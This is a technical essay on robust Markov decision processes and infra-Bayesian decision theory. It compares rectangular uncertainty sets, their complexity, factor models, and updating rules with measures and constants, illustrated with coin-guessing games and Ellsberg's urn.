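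The actual risk stays in this range but changes with the history. A new machine has a risk of 0.05 in its first week. If it survives, it is worn with probability 0.25/0.95 ≈ 0.26, so its risk in the second week is about 0.089. If it keeps running, the risk is about 0.115 in the third week and 0.133 in the fourth, and it gradually approaches 0.2. When the owner replaces a broken machine, the risk returns to 0.05.

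The merged process isn't Markov, so no single transition table over the two merged states can describe it, but it does follow a copolicy of the coarse infra-MDP. After any history of merged states and actions, each original state in the current merged state has some probability. The distribution of the next merged state is the average of the original states' distributions, weighted by these probabilities, and the convex hull contains every such average. The weights can change over time because nature can respond to the history.

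Suppose a breakdown incurs a loss of 1, a working machine incurs none, and γ = 0.9. The coarse model then guarantees a total discounted loss of at most 1.53 when starting from a working machine. Nature attains this bound by keeping the risk at 0.2. In the original MDP, the expected loss is 0.95 from a new machine and 1.19 from a worn one. The guarantee holds in both cases but is fairly loose because the coarse model ignores wear.

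It carries over because a new machine and a worn one have the same weekly loss. In general, the coarse loss for each action must be at least as high as the loss in every original state that the map merges. The simplest choice is

L̃(x, a) = max { L(s, a) : c(s) = x }

Suppose running a worn machine adds 0.1 to the weekly loss. If the coarse model uses this higher loss for every working machine, its bound rises to 2.37, while the true expected loss from a worn machine is 1.78. If it ignores the extra loss because a new machine doesn't have it, the bound stays at 1.53, which is below the true expected loss from a worn machine.

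The guarantee also requires that the agent's policy depend only on the merged states. For any such policy, the worst-case loss in the coarse model is at least the expected loss in the original MDP. An agent that can see the original states may be able to do better.

Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) had already developed a similar model, the bounded-parameter MDP, which also arose from merging states. It gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines the model as representing all the ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie within these bounds.

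Intervals are simple to store, but they can lose information that the convex hull keeps. Suppose that two original states lead to three merged states with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and that the losses from those merged states are 5, 10 and 0. Both distributions have an expected loss of 5, so every distribution in their hull does too. Every distribution in the hull also makes the second and third merged states equally likely. The intervals don't require this, so they allow (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has an expected loss of 6.

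If Nature must choose one ordinary MDP from a bounded-parameter MDP and keep it, the model can't reproduce the machine's gradually rising risk. This doesn't weaken the guarantee for a stationary policy, because a static Nature can do as much harm as a dynamic one. But a policy that learns from past transitions might wrongly rely on the transition probabilities staying fixed.

### What an infra-MDP leaves out

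S-rectangular sets don't fit the transition map of an infra-MDP, because the map has a separate set T(s, a) for each action. The infra-MDP therefore can't represent one unknown quantity governing several actions, as the breakdown risk does in the earlier servicing example. Dropping such a link can lower the maximin value, as in the earlier coin-toss example, where it falls from 1/2 to 0.

A modeller can avoid this loss by making each action a probability distribution d over the original actions. The agent commits to d, and Nature responds to the whole distribution. The set for (s, d) contains each joint distribution d(a) p_a(s′) that the s-rectangular model permits, and the new state records both a and s′. This gives an infra-MDP with the same value if the original sets are closed and convex and Nature is dynamic. But the agent now has infinitely many actions, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply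 directly.

Infra-Bayesianism also has non-crisp beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a form in which each member of a belief consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a return f the value λ E_μ[f] + b. The scale records how much weight the distribution still has after an observation, and the offset keeps the value of the outcomes that the observation ruled out.

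## What happens when the uncertainty set is not rectangular?

One unknown quantity often affects several transitions, and the set of possible transition tables is then usually not rectangular. The modeller can replace this set with its rectangular hull and solve the resulting problem. The hull's maximin value is a valid guarantee, but it may be far below the maximin value for the original set.

Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed probability t, and the agent knows only that t lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first toss pays 1 for heads and the second pays 1 for tails. The expected total is t + (1 − t) = 1 for every t, so the true guarantee is 1. The rectangular hull also allows t = 0.2 for the first toss and t = 0.8 for the second, which lowers the guarantee to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. An agent that plans with the hull would take a sure payment of 0.5 over this game.

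The game is a hedge, like the bet on "black or green" in Ellsberg's urn. Iyengar uses a version of that urn, with blue balls instead of black, to show where rectangularity goes wrong. He adds that these problems disappear if the agent keeps to stationary policies, because static and dynamic Nature then do equal harm. This is true for links across time but not for links across states, because both versions of Nature in his lemma choose separately for each state and action. The game's two tosses happen in different states, and the hull still gives 0.4 even though the agent has no decisions to make. His urn has the same problem, because the draws before and after the news also belong to different states.

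Using the rectangular hull sometimes leaves the guarantee unchanged. For example, if wear on a machine part raises the risk of a breakdown and lowers the chance that a repair succeeds, Nature picks the highest level of wear. That level is worst for both transitions, so Nature gains nothing from choosing them separately. The hull lowers the guarantee only when Nature's worst choices for different transitions conflict.

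A statistical confidence set can link transitions that have no physical connection. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) points out that with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets for a transition table are ellipsoids, which limit the errors of all the rows jointly. A joint limit helps because independent errors rarely all go in the harmful direction. Suppose a policy's reward depends on the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed estimates with the same standard error. A 95 per cent ellipsoid allows an error of about 112 standard errors in the sum. Separate intervals with the same joint confidence must allow about 3.5 standard errors for each estimate, or 347 in total.

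Links between states also bring back the reversals of Ellsberg's urn. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible starting states and one unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In the first state, the agent's best action pays 1 with probability 1 − p. In the second, the agent can take nothing, or accept a bet that wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that knows it will start in the second state refuses the bet, because its worst case is −1. Now suppose a fair coin decides the starting state. If the agent plans to accept the bet half the time, its expected reward is

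½ [ (1 − p) + ½ (2p − 1) ] = ¼

for every p. A plan to refuse the bet guarantees 0, because Nature can set p to 1. The best plan is therefore to accept half the time, but an agent that finds itself in the second state and looks at its worst case from there wants to refuse. No policy is optimal for both starting conditions, even if it can use the whole history.

### What learning adds

In another game, the coin's bias t is fixed at either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent doesn't know which. Each round it guesses heads or tails, sees the toss, and earns 1 if it was right.

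The (s,a)-rectangular hull lets Nature set the bias after seeing the guess, so the agent is guaranteed only a 0.2 chance of winning each round. In the original game, the same t applies to both guesses, and an agent that guesses uniformly at random wins half the time. No stationary policy guarantees more. An agent with memory can do better because it can learn about the bias from past tosses. It can guess the side that has come up more often so far, guessing at random when the counts are tied. Its chance of winning is then 0.5 in the first round, 0.68 in the second, about 0.74 in the fourth and 0.79 in the tenth, and it approaches 0.8 as play continues.

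An agent that has to learn the bias loses only 5/6 of a win in expectation compared with one that knows it from the start, however long the game lasts. Over 100 rounds, the learning agent is guaranteed about 79 expected wins, compared with 50 for random guessing and 20 under the hull.

Iyengar had this advantage in mind when he remarked that stationary policies are not optimal against static Nature and that the best policies are "universal", a term from Thomas Cover's 1991 work on investment rules that adapt to past prices. The remark is false for closed (s,a)-rectangular sets, as the discussion of static Nature showed, but it is true in the guessing game because one bias governs both guesses and can take only two values. If t could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, Nature would set it to 0.5 and the agent would have nothing to learn.

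A link between states can make learning worthwhile even when the coin's bias t can take any value from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose the coin is tossed twice in each round, and the agent earns 1 for guessing the first toss and a bonus of 5 if the two tosses differ. The second toss happens in a different state from the first but has the same bias. The expected bonus is 10t(1 − t), which is 2.5 at t = 0.5 and 1.6 at t = 0.2 or 0.8. Nature now does best to choose an extreme bias, because choosing 0.5 to make learning useless would give the agent too large a bonus. Random guessing guarantees an expected reward of 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 per round, while an agent that learns approaches 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4.

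Grand-Clément proves that with discounting, for any ε above zero, some policy comes within ε of the best guarantee and becomes stationary after finitely many steps. The agent can stop learning at that point because later rewards count for so little. The number of steps may grow without limit as ε shrinks.

### How hard is the general problem?

For a general set, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is hard. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) that when linear constraints define the set, deciding whether a stationary policy's worst-case cost exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as many problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm, and "strongly" means that it stays hard even when all its numbers are small.

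Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. The problem is to decide whether a directed graph has a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. The proof turns the graph into a robust MDP as follows.

Each of the n vertices becomes a state. There is only one action, and so only one policy. The agent starts in state s₀ and earns 1 whenever it is there. Nature may choose any transition table that uses only the graph's edges and in which the probabilities into each state also sum to 1. This condition links the rows, because if one state sends more probability to a destination, the others together must send less there.

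Nature wants to keep the agent away from s₀ for as long as possible. For tables of this kind, the average time τ between visits to s₀ is at most n. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, the agent's expected discounted reward is at least

1 / (1 − γ^n)

It equals this bound only if every return takes exactly n steps. A table with that property exists exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. If the graph has such a cycle, Nature can follow it. Conversely, if such a table exists, Birkhoff's theorem shows that it is a mixture of deterministic tables, each of which must take the agent through all n states before the agent returns. An algorithm that computed the worst case would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. With the rectangular hull, Nature could choose the exits from each state separately and send the agent into any loop that avoids s₀, and such a loop is easy to find.

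*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that finding the best policy for a general convex set is also strongly NP-hard. It adds that gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, find a global optimum in polynomial time if an oracle supplies the gradients. The oracle would have to know the worst table for the current policy, so most of the difficulty lies in Nature's problem of finding that table.

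### Which sets allow dynamic programming?

Iyengar called rectangularity a minimal requirement for the robust Bellman equation. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves a precise version of this claim for static Nature. Wang, Si, Blanchet and Zhou had earlier studied how whether the equation holds depends on the agent's and Nature's ability to use the history.

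For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation lets Nature minimise separately in each state. This gives the right value if one permitted table attains all of these minima at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this the simultaneous solvability property:

for every choice of vectors V_s, some single P in 𝒰 minimises ⟨P_s, V_s⟩ in every state s

where P_s is the part of the table for state s and the brackets denote the sum of products. They prove that the property is necessary as well as sufficient if the equation is to work for every stationary policy, reward function, discount factor and starting distribution.

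Among closed convex sets, only s-rectangular sets have this property. Given any corner of the permitted set for each state, we can choose vectors V_s that make each of these corners the unique minimiser, so some permitted table must contain all of them. (Corners that no linear function singles out need a limiting argument.) The set therefore contains every combination of corners and, because it is convex, the rest of the product. A non-convex set can have the property without being a product, but only because it contains or omits tables that Nature never needs.

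The two-toss coin fails the test because the first toss requires t = 0.2 and the second requires t = 0.8. The worn machine passes for its owner's usual costs, but under the theorem the equation must hold for every reward function. A repair firm that profits from breakdowns but loses money on failed repairs would face a similar conflict.

More sets qualify if rewards don't depend on the next state. Nature then ranks the next states by the same values V wherever the agent is, so its choices in different states conflict less often. Grand-Clément and colleagues call such sets weakly compatible with dynamic programming. When they are closed and convex, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies that learn. But by definition, each of these sets has the same worst-case value as its rectangular hull for every stationary policy, so choosing it over the hull doesn't give a higher guarantee.

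### Factor models

This applies to the best-known model that was meant to be less cautious. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, assume that a few underlying factors drive all the transitions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i u_i(s, a) w_i(s′)

Each factor w_i is an unknown probability distribution over next states, and the weights u_i(s, a) are known. Any uncertainty set can be written in this form with one factor for each state-action pair, so the form alone does not make the problem easier. The useful assumption is r-rectangularity, which lets Nature choose each of the r factors independently from its own set, although transitions from two states that depend on the same factor are still linked.

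In return, the agent has a deterministic stationary optimal policy, which a form of value iteration can find efficiently. The value is also the same whether the agent or Nature commits first. Goyal and Grand-Clement tested the factor model on two numerical examples. Its policy had a better reward than a policy based on an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the estimated probabilities. They took this as evidence that factor models are less conservative.

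Grand-Clément and colleagues later showed that the factor model has the same worst-case values as its (s,a)-rectangular hull. This is because Nature minimizes value by making every factor lead to low-value states, and which states have low value doesn't depend on the current state. The worst choice of w_i is therefore the same wherever the factor appears. They conclude that such models "do not provide a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance". The earlier experiments must have compared the factor model with an s-rectangular set other than its hull, since the hull would have given the same guarantee. Those experiments show that the choice of set matters, but not that the link between states made the difference.

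The equality relies on the factor papers' assumption that rewards don't depend on the next state. Without this assumption it can fail, as it does for the two-toss coin. That game has a single factor, which gives heads probability t and tails probability 1 − t, but one toss pays for heads and the other for tails. The usual remedy, recording each toss in the state and paying the reward one step later, doesn't help here. The two tosses would then lead to different states and need two factors with the same t, which r-rectangularity doesn't allow.

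### Limits on Nature's total freedom

Other models limit how much Nature can do over the whole process. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) proposed k-rectangular sets, which generalise s-rectangular ones. In a k-rectangular set, once Nature has fixed the rows for some states, the options left for the other states must form one of at most k sets.

Suppose an agent passes through three different states, each of which normally pays 1 with probability 0.8. Nature can lower this probability to 0.2, but in only one of the states. The guaranteed expected total is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8, while the rectangular hull gives 0.6 because it lets Nature lower all three probabilities. The original set is k-rectangular with k = 2, because at any point Nature has either used its one reduction or not. If the agent can observe whether Nature has used it, the agent can add that fact to the state and solve the enlarged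 problem by backward recursion.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about dynamic programming, because that theorem covers only recursions over the original states. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem generally depends on the history of the original one. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that research on k-rectangular sets and dynamic programming has covered only finite horizons.

A norm can also limit the total deviation. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) concerns sets of the form

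𝒰 = { P : ‖P − P̂‖_p ≤ β }

where P̂ is the estimated table and β is one allowance for all its rows. If Nature had to decide in advance how to divide β among the rows, each division would give a rectangular set. The whole set is the union of these, so its worst case is the lowest value over all divisions.

For example, suppose an agent passes through 100 states, each of which gives a reward of 1 with an estimated probability of 0.5. Nature may lower each probability, but the squares of the reductions must sum to at most 0.09. Nature's most harmful choice is to lower each probability by 0.03, which reduces the expected total from 50 to 47. In the rectangular hull, Nature can lower every probability by 0.3 at once, and the guaranteed expected total falls to 20.

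### Algorithms for general sets

Li and colleagues developed methods for convex sets with no other special structure. They describe the transition table by q unknown parameters and search for the values that maximize a given policy's cost. Ordinary gradient ascent can get stuck at a local peak, because the cost isn't a concave function of the table. Their first algorithm therefore adds random noise to each step and moves the parameters back into the permitted set if they have left it. In expectation, it comes as close as desired to the true worst case, but their bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with q. When only one parameter is unknown, as with the coin, an agent can try a fine grid of values.

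Their second algorithm is faster but only approximate. At each step, it replaces the cost with a linear approximation, finds the permitted table that is worst for this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops after a number of steps of order 1/ε², and its error is at most

D (2ε + δ)

δ measures how far the set is from being rectangular. It is the largest extra amount Nature could add to the linearised cost if it could use the s-rectangular hull. D is at least 1 and grows when the agent visits the same states with very different frequencies under different tables. The bound also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other under every table in the hull.

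If the set is s-rectangular, δ is zero and the algorithm finds the true worst case to any desired accuracy. For the two-toss coin without discounting, the same calculation gives δ = 0.6. This equals the gap between the true guarantee and the hull's, so the error bound is no improvement on the hull, although the algorithm's actual error may be much smaller.

Li and colleagues search for a good policy with an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. The method takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations to come within ε of the best guarantee. The hardness described above still applies, because each iteration includes an evaluation. They consider only stationary policies, so their method would miss any gain from learning.

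### Are rectangular sets too cautious?

Goyal and Grand-Clement object that rectangular sets let Nature perturb each state independently, even when the perturbations have common causes. Li and colleagues, citing experiments by Wiesemann and colleagues, add that a policy computed from the hull may perform poorly on new data.

One reply is that the unknown quantities may change over time, so an agent that assumes they are fixed also takes a risk. The guessing game shows how large this risk can be. The table gives the long-run winning rate that each way of guessing guarantees.

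| Agent's guess | Bias fixed at 0.2 or 0.8 | Bias may change every round | Nature also sees the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Side that has come up more often | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.2 |

If the bias can change, Nature always sets it against the side that is ahead, and the agent that relies on its record does worse than one that guesses at random. This is a good reason not to count on 0.8 without evidence that the bias is stable, but it doesn't justify the hull's figure of 0.2, which requires Nature to react to the guess itself.

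When change is slow, the reply also proves less than it seems to. If the two-toss coin's bias can move by at most 0.1 between tosses, the guarantee is 0.9. The hull gives 0.4 because it lets the bias move anywhere in its range between tosses. For links like this one, the criticism that the hull is too cautious seems right to me, and its best defence is that it is easy to compute and its guarantee is valid.

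But rectangular sets aren't always too conservative. Taking the rectangular hull doesn't make the worst case any worse in factor models with the usual rewards, and neither does letting the extinction risk vary from year to year in the tiger model.

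## How does infra-Bayesianism handle beliefs that are not rectangular?

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a non-rectangular set instead of replacing it with its rectangular hull. It can do this because a hidden state lets a modeller specify that Nature chooses once and can't revise its choice, and a new update rule lets the agent respond to new information without abandoning a plan that was best at the start.

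### Hidden states

In an infra-MDP the agent always sees the current state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it sees only an observation that depends on the state. An infra-POMDP (a crisp supra-POMDP when stated with losses) makes the same change to an infra-MDP. It is a tuple

(S, Θ₀, A, O, T, B, L, γ)

where O is the set of observations and B(s) is what the agent observes in state s. Θ₀ is a credal set of distributions over the starting state, and T(s, a) is a credal set over next states, as before. The agent's policy can use only past observations and actions, while Nature sees the states too. A copolicy picks a distribution from Θ₀ at the start and then one from T(s, a) after each history of states and actions that ends in s and a.

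The guessing game with a coin of fixed bias fits this form. The hidden state records the bias, 0.2 or 0.8, and the latest toss. Θ₀ contains every distribution over the two biases. Each T(s, a) has a single member, which keeps the bias the same and draws the next toss from it. Nature therefore chooses only once, before the first toss. If the agent could see the whole state, it would know the bias and win 80 per cent of its guesses from the first round.

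The worst Nature can do is give each bias probability 1/2. Against that mixture, the agent's best policy is to guess the side that has come up more often. This policy wins equally often under both biases, so no other mixture lowers its win rate. The hidden state therefore restores the guarantee that was lost by taking the rectangular hull. It also restores the guarantee of 1 in the two-toss game, where the hull gave 0.4.

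### From causal laws to hidden states

The coin is one case of a general result that any crisp causal law can be written as an infra-POMDP (Proposition 2, a companion to the proposition about stationary policies in infra-MDPs). Many of these laws can't be written as an infra-MDP.

Take a law Λ, which assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) over histories. An environment μ is compatible with Λ if μ^π belongs to Λ(π) for every policy π. Let E be the set of all compatible environments. A state of the new model is a pair (μ, h), where μ is an environment in E and h is the history so far. Θ₀ contains every distribution over pairs whose history is empty. When the agent takes action a in state (μ, h), the model draws an observation o from μ(h, a) and moves to

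(μ, hao)

The agent sees o but never μ. As with the coin, all of Nature's freedom lies in the opening choice.

Letting Nature first choose a distribution ζ over E leaves the belief Λ unchanged. Under a policy π, the histories then follow the mixture of the distributions μ^π, weighted by ζ. Each μ^π belongs to Λ(π), which is closed and convex, so the mixture does too. Conversely, E includes the environments that generated Λ, and the mixtures and limits of their distributions under π make up all of Λ(π).

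E may also include environments that were not explicitly specified. Suppose one environment always returns the observation 0, another always returns 1, and a third returns 0 after one action and 1 after the other. To an agent that always takes the same action, the third environment looks exactly like one of the first two. Appel calls such environments chameleon environments. Adding one does not change the worst case, because under any policy it produces a distribution that Nature could already produce.

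Every infra-POMDP also generates a law, since each copolicy, together with the observation map B, defines an environment. Converting a law to an infra-POMDP and back recovers the original law. Infra-POMDPs can therefore express every belief that crisp causal laws can.

### What hidden states cost

The construction proves that a model exists, but it is impractical for computation because E is usually infinite and the states contain whole histories. In the guessing game, two guesses and two outcomes per round give 4^n histories after n rounds, which is more than a million after ten. A modeller who knows the structure of the problem can use much simpler states. For the coin, the bias and the latest toss are enough.

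Even a small hidden state rules out the easy dynamic program, because the agent can't base its actions on a state it doesn't see, and the latest observation is a poor substitute. An agent that always guesses the side that came up last wins 68 per cent of the rounds after the first, while one that counts all the tosses approaches 80 per cent.

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can compute a posterior distribution over the hidden state and plan as if that posterior were the state. But there are infinitely many posteriors, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Infra-POMDPs are at least as hard as ordinary POMDPs, since an ordinary POMDP is an infra-POMDP whose credal sets each have one member.

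An infra-POMDP has a further difficulty, because there is no single posterior. Suppose the guessing agent applies Bayes' rule to every member of Θ₀ separately. A prior that gives the bias 0.8 probability p turns, after one head, into a posterior that gives it

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

This posterior ranges from 0 to 1 as p does, so the agent's set of beliefs about the bias is the same as before the toss, even after a thousand tosses. An agent that judged each guess by the worst case over this set would guess at random forever. The plan that was best at the start uses the results of the tosses to choose later guesses, but an agent that updates each prior separately wouldn't follow it. This is Ellsberg's reversal again, and adding a hidden state alone doesn't prevent it.

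### Measures and constants

Kosoy and Appel's cure is to store more than posterior probabilities. A belief becomes a set of pairs (m, b). The measure m gives each outcome a non-negative weight, and the weights need not add up to 1. The constant b is a non-negative amount of reward. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a return f has the value

V(f) = min over (m, b) of [ m(f) + b ]

where m(f) is the sum of f over all outcomes, weighted by m. A crisp belief is the special case in which every measure is a probability distribution and every constant is 0.

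Now suppose the agent learns that an event F has occurred. It knows what reward g its plan would have brought if F had not occurred. The update changes each pair in two ways. It deletes the weight that m gives to outcomes outside F, without rescaling the rest, and it adds to b the reward that m predicted there:

(m, b) → ( m restricted to F, b + m(g outside F) )

The constant thus stores the reward the agent expected on branches that did not occur. If one distribution gave the observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the total weights left in m are 0.5 and 0.01, so later events count for much more under the first distribution.

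A final step puts the values back on a scale from 0 to 1. Write V[f, g] for the value, before the news, of a plan that returns f inside F and g outside it. The update subtracts V[0, g] from every constant and divides both parts of every pair by

P = V[1, g] − V[0, g]

which is the gap between the best and the worst that could still happen. If V_F is the value after the news, these definitions give

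V[f, g] = V[0, g] + P · V_F(f)

Dynamic consistency follows from this line. V[0, g] and P are the same for every f, so if P is above zero, the agent ranks two continuations after the news the same way it ranked the corresponding plans before it. The argument does not depend on the shape of the set or the order in which news arrives.

If P is zero, nothing the agent does after the news affects the worst case. The update is then undefined, much as Bayes' rule is undefined for news of probability zero.

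An agent with a single prior can ignore all this because the constant is the same for every option. The subtraction removes it, and dividing by P gives Bayes' rule. With several priors, the constant differs between priors and helps determine which prior is worst.

### The urn again

In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green, both bets pay 1 if the ball is green. After the news "not green", the prior with probability q of black keeps a weight of 1/3 on red and q on black. Its constant is 2/3 − q, the chance it gave to winning on green. Three of the priors look like this:

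| q | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | "Black or green" | "Red or green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The bet on "black or green" is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 under every prior, and the worst case for "red or green" is 1/3, at q = 2/3. The final step changes neither value, because V[0, g] = 0 and P = 1. Both values are the same as before the news, so an agent that paid to exchange "red or green" for "black or green" would not pay again to reverse the exchange.

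When the agent updated prior by prior, the worst case for "black or green" was q = 0, where the urn has no black balls. The constant offsets the bet's low value under that prior, because an urn without black balls has 60 green ones, and the agent's plan would have done well if the ball had been green.

The result depends on what a green ball would have paid. If the agent bets on plain red or plain black, a green ball pays nothing, so all the constants are 0 and P is 1/3, the lowest probability that any prior gives to "not green". After rescaling, red is worth 1 and black is worth 0, so the agent prefers red, as it did at the start. Red is worth 1, even though it isn't certain to win, because in the worst case, an urn with no black balls, red wins whenever the ball isn't green.

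So the same news about the same urn can lead an infra-Bayesian agent to different beliefs, depending on its utility function and its plan. A Bayesian, by contrast, can compute a posterior once and use it for any purpose.

### Updating in the course of a policy

For an agent that acts, the reward on other branches also depends on what it would have done there. Appel and Kosoy extend the update rule to this case in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*. A belief function assigns a set of pairs to each policy, including policies that specify only some of the agent's actions. To update on a history h, the agent needs h itself, its utility function, and what it would do in every situation that doesn't continue h. A comment on the post adds that updating a crisp belief generally gives one that isn't crisp, so an agent that starts with an ordinary credal set soon needs the constants.

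The guessing game shows the extended rule at work. Suppose there are two tosses and only the second guess counts. The agent plans to guess whichever side came up first, and the first toss is heads. Under the bias 0.8 this had probability 0.8. The constant is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because tails had probability 0.2 and a guess of tails would then have won with probability 0.2. Under the bias 0.2 the weight is 0.2 and the constant is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The three possible guesses have these worst-case values:

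| Second guess | Bayes' rule, prior by prior | With constants, before rescaling | With constants, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| Tails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

The agent that keeps the constants guesses heads, as it planned. After rescaling, its values are the same as if it knew the coin favoured heads. The agent that updates prior by prior guesses at random.

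The rule preserves a good plan but doesn't guarantee that the agent finds one. Suppose the agent had instead planned to guess heads after a first toss of tails. The constant is then 0.16 under both biases. After a first toss of heads, guessing heads is worth 0.2 in the worst case and guessing tails is worth 0.32, so the agent does best to guess tails. By symmetry, if it plans to guess tails after heads, its best guess after tails is heads. This plan guarantees only 0.32, but changing the guess on one branch alone doesn't improve it. To reach 0.68, the agent has to change both guesses together.

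An agent may also have a prior over several beliefs of this kind. Before any news, it values a plan by averaging each belief's worst case, weighted by the prior. On receiving news, it multiplies each belief's weight by that belief's P and rescales the weights, so P replaces the probability of the evidence in Bayes' rule. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* warns that P isn't additive and is better understood as a scale factor than as a probability. In the urn example, P for "not green" was 1 with one pair of bets and 1/3 with the other.

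This usefully stops hypotheses of despair from affecting the agent's plans. Suppose an agent gives 5 per cent of its prior to the belief that anything may happen, including a meteor strike that makes all its efforts worthless. Every action has the same worst case under that belief, so P is zero and the belief drops out at the next update. The agent then plans with the hypotheses under which its choices matter.

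### Other ways out of the conflict

Epstein and Schneider's agent ignores branches that its observations have ruled out, so in the urn example it has to act on the rectangular hull of its beliefs and give up half of the guaranteed winnings. An infra-Bayesian agent still takes those branches into account, so it can keep its original set of beliefs. This requires more memory, because the agent has to keep track of past alternatives, and more computation, because it can no longer plan for each branch separately.

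Hanany and Klibanoff took a position between these in *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2007). Their agent updates by Bayes' rule but may first discard some of its priors. It must choose which to discard, based on the options it had and the plan it chose, so that the plan is still best after the news. In the urn, an agent that chose "black or green" could keep only the priors with q of at least 1/3. After "not green", black then has a probability between 1/2 and 2/3 and red one between 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent stays with its bet. If the options had been red alone and black alone, it would have chosen red and would now need beliefs that favour red. The agent doesn't use rewards on other branches in its calculations after the news, but they still determine which priors it keeps. This departs less from ordinary updating than Kosoy and Appel's approach does, since the agent ends up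 with an ordinary set of probability distributions. But discarding priors because they conflict with a plan is hard to describe as learning about the urn.

In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2011), Siniscalchi accepts the conflict and develops consistent planning, an idea Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. The agent predicts what it will want later and chooses the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Suppose the urn's prize is $90 and the agent can exchange bets after the news. It foresees that it will switch to "red or green" if the ball isn't green, so choosing "black or green" now guarantees an expectation of only $30. A binding commitment to "black or green" would raise that to $60, so the agent would pay up to $30 for one. An infra-Bayesian agent gets the guaranteed expectation of $60 without buying a commitment.

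Macroeconomists had a version of the same argument. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent imported robust control into economics with agents who have one reference model q and guard against every model close to it. In one form of their theory, a single budget limits the relative entropy between the true model p and q over the whole future. For two stages the entropy splits as follows:

D(p ‖ q) = D(news) + Σ p(news) · D(what follows the news)

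Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the news is equally likely to be F or G. If Nature leaves those probabilities unchanged, it can distort what follows F by 0.2, but only if it doesn't distort what follows G. The set therefore isn't rectangular, and its rectangular hull would let Nature distort both branches by at least 0.2 at once.

Epstein and Schneider objected that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it updates prior by prior. Hansen, Sargent, Turmuhambetova and Williams replied in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2006) by making the problem recursive, with the remaining entropy as an extra state variable. After F, the agent guards only against the distortion that Nature had assigned to that branch, which depends on what Nature stood to gain after G. The agent's preferences therefore still depend on branches that didn't occur, which Epstein and Schneider's axiom of conditional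 preference forbids. The two sides disagreed more about that axiom than about the mathematics.

A second form of Hansen and Sargent's theory avoids the dispute by charging Nature a price θ for each unit of entropy instead of giving it a budget:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[f] + θ · D(p ‖ q) }

Each candidate is a probability distribution with a constant attached, so together they also form an infra-Bayesian belief, though not a crisp one. Because the entropy splits stage by stage, so does the constant. Nature's best distortion after F therefore no longer depends on what follows G, so the agent can plan backwards and ignore the branches it didn't reach. This doesn't contradict Epstein and Schneider's theorem, which covers only agents with plain sets of priors.

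### Should past possibilities matter?

Many people find it strange that an agent should care about rewards it can no longer get. A reader of the original infra-Bayesian posts argued this point with a modified version of one of the posts' examples. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up. In the second, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

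Before the toss, always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, and naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.3, so the agent plans to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1, while saying "tails" may earn nothing. The infra-Bayesian update still recommends "tails", because the constants it adds, 0.5 × 1 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 in the second, make up for the poor result in the first. The reader saw no reason to prefer the plan made before the toss to the choice that looks better after it.

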